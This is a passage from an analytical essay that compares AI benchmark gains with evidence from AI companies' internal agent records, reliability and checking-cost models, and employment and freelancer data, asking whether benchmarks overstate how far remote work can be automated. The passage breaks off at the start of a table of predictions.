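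The results for evaluation design have improved, however. A year earlier, METR rated the models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If nobody would use the evaluations these models design, the bar presumably marks a promising design that still needs work. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has only a few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will get better at them.

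In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the more specific skill of choosing between research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate AI safety research proposals, then asked experienced researchers to score each one from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their scores. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

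Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 therefore got a little over a third of the way from guessing to human agreement. This fraction is uncertain because, with 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. A model that disagreed with them because it was a better judge of research would get a low score. Nothing in the results suggests this has happened, but the test couldn't detect it. The researchers also had to leave out pairs they weren't confident about, for which there may be no human consensus for a model to match.

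The low scores add to the doubts that the Remote Labor Index raised about training AI with AI judges. A judge that agrees with experts 60% of the time would reward the wrong proposal in two out of five pairs.

AI does much better when an experiment can settle who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives models a fixed problem in AI research and asks them to design a series of experiments. A separate coding agent runs all the experiments, so the score depends on which experiments the model chooses and what it concludes, not on its programming. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the test's eight problems, with at least two on each, and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the baseline.

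He measures skill by how much computing a researcher needs:

multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43% as much computing as the best expert. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. Sherburn finds that the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when he looks at the models' final scores instead, he finds a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Whichever pace is right, AI has passed good human researchers at a task that most people would call a matter of judgment.

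*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Is the gap closing or only moving to harder work?

In the kinds of programming METR studied, the gap between passing a test and satisfying a person has probably narrowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Within about a year, AI tools went from measurably slowing developers down to probably speeding them up.

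Training may narrow the gap further, because companies can turn some of what reviewers want into a score. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing its tasks and detailed criteria for deciding whether they would merge the result. Developers can train models to meet such criteria, much as they trained them to pass tests.

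METR's merge study provides weak evidence that the gap was instead growing. The maintainers' approval rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5 points. If the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Repeating the study with models from late 2026 would answer the question much better and take only a handful of maintainers.

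Meanwhile, people have begun to give AI harder work, which exposes new weaknesses. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) found that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

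The gap between passing tests and producing work that people accept closes when someone can define a good result well enough for developers to train on it, as with code quality and perhaps the design of experiments. It remains wide for work such as choosing a research question, where experts often disagree and may wait years to find out who was right. This supports the automation reading for a large amount of skilled work, including some that seemed to need human judgment a year ago. It also supports the validity reading, because it is a good reason not to extend the curves for checkable tasks to everything else.

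Most office work needs a more ordinary kind of judgment than research does. A bookkeeper has to notice when a payment looks wrong, and two bookkeepers would probably agree about that more often than two safety researchers would agree about a proposal. Poor results on TASTE are therefore weak evidence that bookkeeping is safe from automation. Hong gave six models real office tasks, which are a closer comparison, and even the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short of the standard for an employee. But those tasks come from a single research organisation, and one round of testing can't show how quickly the models are approaching that standard.

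## What AI companies' own records show

AI companies can learn how agents handle real work by examining how they perform on tasks their own researchers delegate. These tasks weren't written as tests, and the researchers want the results. AI research is an unusual kind of remote cognitive work, but it offers agents about the best conditions available because the staff know the tools well, can use models that the public can't, and often spend thousands of dollars a day on them.

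### How often agents finish what researchers give them

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents are changing the company's research. The table shows how often agents completed delegated tasks without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
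|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company estimates success. An AI agent classifies tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI counts only those with a known outcome. It uses an estimate of how long a person would have taken as a proxy for difficulty. The November figures also rely on estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

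An AI that marks another AI's work may score it too highly, as the AI judge did on the Remote Labor Index. Using known outcomes reduces that risk but may favour tasks that are easy to check, on which agents tend to do best. The success rates could therefore be too high.

They also vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This is odd if agents do best where a program can check the result, since code is easier to test than a judgment that a training run looks healthy. Perhaps serving code is harder because it has to be very fast as well as correct. Monitoring may also look easier than it is, because an agent that reports no problems will be right whenever nothing goes wrong.

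### The automated "research intern"

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, it reported that agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

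Both statements can be true. The definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that completes one three-day task in five could qualify. The definition also covers only well-defined tasks, while the November figures cover any tasks researchers chose to delegate.

The biggest difference is that an intern may have help. OpenAI found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports define success the same way, agents completed more than 70% of these tasks, with or without help. The real figure is probably lower, because agents need less help as they improve. But the calculation shows how an agent can be very useful to a researcher who checks on it and still fail most of the time when left alone.

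OpenAI had an interest in declaring the goal met because it had publicly announced the September deadline a year earlier and sells Codex, the coding agent its researchers use. The November success rates are more credible because they are less flattering to the company. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Are benchmarks 33 times too optimistic?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the boom in solar power, thinks these records contradict METR's time-horizon curve. He had already questioned whether AI will rapidly improve itself in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). In November, Naam calculated that 80% time horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The calculation has four steps:

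1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale that combines many benchmarks.
2. Convert the score into an 80% time horizon, using the relationship between the ECI and METR's horizons.
3. Estimate the 80% horizon for the company's own research tasks from its records.
4. Divide the converted horizon by the internal one.

For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 come from a fairer comparison, which matches the models on both sides. If the internal horizons are again 12 and 9 minutes, the converted horizons in that comparison are between six and seven hours.

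OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on the 12 minutes. METR's formula assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart:

log-odds at 2.8 hours = log(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16

log-odds at 5.7 hours = log(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62

The log-odds of success fall by 0.46 each time task length doubles. They are zero at the 50% horizon, which is 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours. They are 1.39 at the 80% horizon, which is 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 16 minutes. This is close to Naam's figure, but it relies on extrapolating well below two hours, the shortest task length in the range.

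Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Google has some incentive to report this, because a model that greatly sped up AI research would raise harder questions about safety.

### Testing the ratio

One objection to Naam's ratio is that the ECI is a poor way to estimate a time horizon, and METR's direct measurements suggest that this matters. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, but at 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same is true of today's best models, their 80% horizon is about 5 hours. The 26.7 hours converted from the ECI therefore looks about five times too long, which greatly weakens the ratio of 133. The ratio of 33 is affected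 much less. It implies a converted horizon of 6.6 hours, and using 5 hours instead lowers the ratio to about 25.

Impossible tasks make a bigger difference. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work, or leave out information the agent needs. OpenAI found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a published benchmark, so similar problems in everyday requests would not be surprising. If one delegated task in five is impossible, whatever its length, the agents' success rates of 46% and 35% rise to 57.5% and about 44% on the possible tasks. Repeating the calculation with these rates gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. If more than one task in five were impossible, agents could never reach 80% on the full set, so it would have no 80% horizon.

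However, some of these failures would matter to an employer. Real work includes unclear requests, and a good employee notices what is missing and asks for it. When an agent asks for missing information, the researcher's answer may count as an intervention.

OpenAI and METR may also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, a task that OpenAI counts as one hour might count as two or more on METR's scale. The table shows how the ratio shrinks with each change, assuming one OpenAI hour equals two METR hours.

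| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's, with matching models | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| With METR's direct measurements | 4.9 hours | 12 minutes | 25 |
| Also with one task in five impossible | 4.9 hours | 32 minutes | 9 |
| Also with OpenAI's hours counted double | 4.9 hours | 64 minutes | 5 |

The last two changes rest on reasonable guesses, and they show that 33 is very uncertain. A large gap remains even after these changes. The simplest explanation for it is Naam's, that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and real work is messier.

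If Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, those two companies' records are weak evidence about the best AI. That could explain part of the ratio of 133, which uses the best models from any company, but not the ratio of 33, which uses matched models. A 33-fold difference is also about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's recent pace. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer than that on ARC-AGI-3, where which of them comes first depends on the scaffold.

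People may also delegate harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. For example, agents might now succeed on 60% of the kinds of task that researchers delegated in March, but on only 32% of the harder tasks that researchers used to do themselves. If researchers delegate both equally often, the overall success rate is 46%. Researchers may also have learned what not to delegate, which would exaggerate the progress. OpenAI could settle this by giving the October agents a sample of the tasks from March.

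This matters because Naam argues the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's curve would predict. The published success rates partly support this finding. By the method above, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. Impossible tasks could explain the difference, because they lower high success rates the most. If they made up a fifth of the total in both months, the 80% horizon rose from 19 to 44 minutes, doubling about every six months.

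If the 50% horizon for OpenAI's delegated research doubled every five months, it would reach a working week in mid-2028 and a work-year in late 2030. This extrapolation is very rough, because data from two dates are too few to establish a trend. On METR's curve, the horizon would reach a work-year in autumn 2028 at the recent pace, or in summer 2030 at the long-run pace. Naam's figures support delaying forecasts by a couple of years more than they support dismissing METR's curve.

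### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures how fast the company's models improve, whether people or AI do the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

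METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has roughly doubled relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

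The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the Claude Mythos models and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. If part of the speedup was a one-off jump, a forecast that extends the full doubling could be too aggressive even if METR's average is right.

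METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. With the lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup, AI alone would make it about 1.3 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

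Separating AI's contribution from ordinary research is difficult. After METR examined a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, the long first stage of training, gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that human research alone could explain it. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The writer doesn't claim to know this is true, but such a burst of delayed progress would look much like AI speeding up research.

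Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check METR's finding that no clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

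### What Anthropic reports about itself

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements, which differed in emphasis. In the report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A fuller version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the fuller version.

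The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it has large consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The company thus has a reason to keep its estimate low. Having just sold shares to the public, it also has a reason to make its progress look fast, so it is hard to guess in which direction its figures might be biased.

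Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and partly uses ratings that Claude produced.

OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on work that researchers chose to delegate, so it is not directly comparable with the 26%. If researchers delegated half of their work, measured in hours, and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would complete 23% of the total. The two companies could therefore be at a similar stage of automation.

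Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than what Claude already does. OpenAI's data suggest otherwise, since high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August, even though the company was using agents more for every kind of research activity.

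### More activity does not mean equal progress

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. Median use rose from just over $600 per researcher per day in August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest users reached about $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

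None of these figures measures research. Runtime includes the nights an agent spends on a bad idea, and spending rises when the model is more expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about the 3.1 workdays. The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

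The limit Kwa describes applies to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, since coding is only part of research. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also expects overall progress to be slower than these measures of activity suggest.

Choosing good ideas may be one such bottleneck. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

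OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person does 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work. That is a very large gain, but far less than one might expect from 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

The question was hypothetical, and METR (2026) has found problems with a similar staff survey. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's survey of AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Temporarily removing agents from randomly chosen OpenAI teams would give a better answer, but OpenAI's survey suggests that few teams would volunteer.

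## From tasks to jobs: reliability, checking costs and employment

OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, but the company still needs the researchers. An agent can be worth using long before it can replace anyone. The time between the two depends on how mistakes add up over a large piece of work, how much it costs to check the results, and how much of the job AI can't do at all.

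### How errors add up

Suppose closing a company's books for the month takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

chance of success = p^20

If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it closes the books correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A test of single steps would show this as a four-point gain on a nearly saturated benchmark, although the agent has become more than twice as likely to finish the job correctly. The agent could also reach 82% by repairing its mistakes. If it still gets 5% of the steps wrong but notices and fixes four out of five errors, only 1% of the steps stay wrong.

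Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's time horizons. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, h, and for a task that takes a person time t,

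chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In this model, the length of task AI can complete falls sharply as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. The 99% horizon is therefore about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. If METR's recent pace continues, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in September 2027 and the 99% horizon in mid-2029. At the long-run pace, the dates would be June 2028 and early 2032.

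Real agents don't quite follow this rule. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, not three times. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls over the course of the task when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people is about 0.37. The table applies the formulas to GPT-5, using its original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

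| Formula | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 9% |
| METR's curve | 29 seconds | 25 minutes | 26% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 7 seconds | 21 minutes | 23% |

METR's curve and Hamilton's formula fit the data about equally well but give very different predictions for very short tasks. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work requires 99% reliability.

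It is also unclear whether failure rates really fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will fail 28% of all tasks in the first hour. In the tenth hour, it will fail only 7% of the tasks it is still getting right, because it has already failed nearly all the hard ones.

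Zhao then tested two open models on generated tasks, giving each model the same opening steps in a shorter task and in one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was longer. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of material in the prompt. If the same happens in office work, multiplying success rates from short tests will overestimate how well agents handle long jobs, though an agent that checks its own work well could do better than that estimate.

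### When checking pays

An employer can live with a fairly unreliable agent if somebody checks its work. Suppose a person charges $1,000 for a task, an AI attempt costs $50 and a review costs $200. If the AI's work fails the review, the person does the task from scratch. With a success rate of p, the expected cost is

cost = $50 + $200 + (1 − p) × $1,000

This is less than $1,000 whenever p is above 25%. But at success rates just above that, people still do nearly all the work.

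| AI success rate | Expected cost per task | Part of it that pays for human work |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,000 | $950 |
| 50% | $750 | $700 |
| 90% | $350 | $300 |
| 100% | $250 | $200 |

Companies can therefore have good reason to spend heavily on AI while employing almost as many people as before. This is one reason AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how many workers AI has replaced. GDPval's figures for GPT-5 give a similar threshold. Reviewing the model's output took 109 minutes and doing the task by hand took 404, so using the model saved time if it succeeded on more than 28% of tasks. It succeeded on 39%, and the saving was small.

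To replace people altogether, the employer also has to drop the review, so the harm from an undetected failure matters. Suppose such a failure costs $10,000, perhaps because the client leaves. Without review, the expected cost is $50 plus $10,000 times the failure rate, which is cheaper than with review only if the AI succeeds more than about 98% of the time. If a failure costs $100,000, the threshold is 99.8%. But if a failure costs only the $1,000 it takes to redo the work, skipping the review is cheaper whatever the success rate. AI can therefore replace people much sooner in work where mistakes cost little and are easy to notice, such as drafting internal summaries, than in work such as filing taxes.

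The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worth nothing. In practice, clients often try to have the AI's work repaired. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), which cites The Guardian, reports that listings for repairing AI output rose 87% in a year on Freelancer.com and 70% on Upwork. Freelancer.com had 10,760 such listings between August 2025 and June 2026. One client wanted a freelancer to fix faults such as extra fingers in about 100 AI-generated images for a tarot deck. The freelancer estimated that one image could take two or three hours, and sometimes turns down such work because starting again would be easier.

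The growth in repair listings shows that some clients underestimate the cost of bringing a cheap first draft up to a professional standard. It doesn't show that AI's work is getting worse, because part of the growth comes from more people using AI.

### What happens to the rest of the job

Even a perfectly reliable AI saves only the hours it can take over. The limit that Kwa described for coding applies to any job. If AI does 80% of the hours instantly, a worker can get through at most five times as much work. The limit rises to 20 times if AI does 95% of the hours and 100 times if it does 99%.

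A fivefold gain could mean that an employer needs a fifth as many people, or that customers buy five times as much. Economists who expect workers to benefit point out that automation can make the remaining tasks more valuable. According to earlier research on technological change, summarised in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while complementary tasks it doesn't perform tend to gain value.

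For example, an accountant might charge $1,000 per client for eight hours of record-keeping and two hours of advice. If AI takes over the record-keeping at almost no cost, she can advise five clients in the same ten hours. Even if competition pushes the fee down to $400, she earns $2,000 for those hours instead of $1,000. Her profession as a whole does well only if the lower fee attracts enough new clients. If the number of clients only doubles, the total hours of work for accountants fall by 60%.

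OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives other reasons why an occupation might survive when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may require a human to be accountable, or the work may need someone physically present. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasons are plausible. However, they may apply to only part of a job. For example, a client may want a human accountant to sign the accounts but not care who prepared them.

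The accountant's gains depend on AI being unable to do some part of her job. The Epoch AI writer who tried to automate three work tasks in February expected new bottlenecks to appear as old ones went, but concluded that "the last bottlenecks will eventually fall". The writer guessed that AI would do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029 and all of it a handful of years later. Once AI gives advice as well as the accountant does, and clients are happy to take it, competition will push her fee towards the cost of running the model.

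Employment could fall well before that. When AI takes over 80% of the hours, the number of clients has to grow fivefold to keep every accountant busy. At 95% it has to grow twentyfold, and few markets can grow that much. The economists' case is therefore strongest midway through automation, when AI has made the service much cheaper but still needs a lot of human help.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

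Some of the best US data on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses ADP's records for 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lab ranked more than 730 occupations by exposure to AI and calculated how fast employment had grown since then.

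| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

Over the whole period, those rates mean that employment fell by about 12% among young workers in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 7% in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides grew. The difference shrinks with age. The lab found weak signs of the same pattern among workers up to 34 and none among the oldest.

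These results continue an earlier study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data to September 2025. It found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employers had mostly adjusted the number of workers rather than their pay.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, where people tend to hand whole tasks over to AI. The lab found no clear relationship with how often people use AI as a collaborator. This is what one would expect if AI were causing the decline, but it doesn't prove it, and other researchers disagree:

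- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms had nothing to do with whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, however, got similar results after leaving out occupations that people can do remotely.
- Tucker found that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.
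- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, which supports the Stanford results.

The sample leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years, so it misses any jobs that moved to new companies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that the sample doesn't represent the whole US labour market.

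Several studies of the whole workforce, including one from the Budget Lab at Yale, have found little or no relationship between AI exposure and employment. These findings are compatible with an effect on young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed occupations employed 38.3% of all workers. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations would make up about 2.8% of the sample. A 19-point gap in their employment would change total employment by only about half a percent.

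The wider economy shows few signs of a sudden change. The lab tracks 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income going to owners of capital, was already rising long before ChatGPT. Productivity growth remained in line with its recent levels.

### Demand for freelancers

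Freelance markets should react to AI faster than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting projects. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, makes this point and collects figures for Upwork. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (by 32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI was reducing activity on contracts worth $500 or less.

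Counting postings may exaggerate how much paid work has disappeared, because small projects count as much as large ones. Upwork (2026) reported $914 million in services sold through its platform in the third quarter and described a shift towards larger clients and more complex work. Some of the lost projects may also have moved to other platforms or to clients' own staff.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a UCLA working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, job history, client ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Clients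 also moved towards cheaper workers.

This is some evidence against the view that automation raises the value of the remaining human skills. If AI brings a mediocre writer's work up to an acceptable standard, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good writer. But the effect is modest and was measured on one platform where clients can compare prices very easily.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a more optimistic study, in which AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main comparisons, which adjust for the type of work and the month of posting:

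| AI-related projects compared with others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price projects | about 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | about 41% more |

Freelancers on AI-related projects were apparently getting more work, but at almost the same hourly rate. This somewhat supports the claim that AI creates demand for new kinds of work, but not the claim that it makes an hour of human work more valuable.

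The study's price and hours data run to April 2026 and leave out the top 1% of posted prices. The fixed-price and hourly figures come from different contracts, so combining them wouldn't show what a freelancer earned. Clients with big budgets may be more likely to ask for AI, in which case AI didn't cause the difference. The comparison also covers only projects that clients posted, so it misses jobs lost when, for example, someone used a chatbot to translate a brochure instead of hiring a translator.

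### Why small employment effects settle little

Employment figures alone can't show whether AI is as capable as the benchmarks suggest, because they also depend on how many firms use it. Suppose AI could take over 40% of the hours in bookkeeping, but only one firm in five has reorganised its work to use it. If the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, demand for bookkeepers' hours falls by 8%. It also falls by 8% if AI can take over only 8% of the hours and every firm uses it. People who hold the validity reading sometimes overlook slow adoption when they argue that many more people would have lost their jobs if AI were as capable as the benchmarks suggest.

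Adoption seems far from complete. Bick and colleagues conclude from a nationally representative US survey that generative AI use at work is "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use it for many tasks, but within most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. People doing nearly the same work differ in whether they use AI, so the models' limitations can't fully explain why adoption is incomplete.

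Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found that AI adoption was widespread, with US firms ahead, and that firms expected to expand every use of AI except text generation over the next three years. Managers' plans are weak evidence about the future, and a firm can adopt AI without changing anyone's job. But the survey gives little reason to think companies have already got all they can from current models.

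The decline in employment among young workers is similarly ambiguous, in the other direction. A company may stop hiring junior programmers because AI does their work, or because its managers expect AI to do it soon. In the second case, employment would fall before anyone knew whether the managers were right.

The data are also old by the standards of AI progress. The Stanford payroll records and the price data from OpenAI and Upwork both stop in April 2026. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was still below 10% then, but it reached 41.3% in November. None of these studies would yet show whether companies began replacing freelancers after Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

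## Observations that would tell the two readings apart

Employment data may stay hard to interpret for years, but other results could show sooner whether benchmark progress is a good guide to the automation of remote work. The most useful results are those that supporters of the two readings would predict differently.

### What each reading predicts

A person can hold the validity reading and still expect rapid automation for other reasons. The table gives the predictions of someone who holds it and has no such reasons. The predictions are for the end of 2027 unless the table gives another date. The thresholds in the last column are rough, and anyone using the table should choose their own before the results come in.

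| Observation and latest value | Automation reading predicts | Validity reading predicts | What would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|
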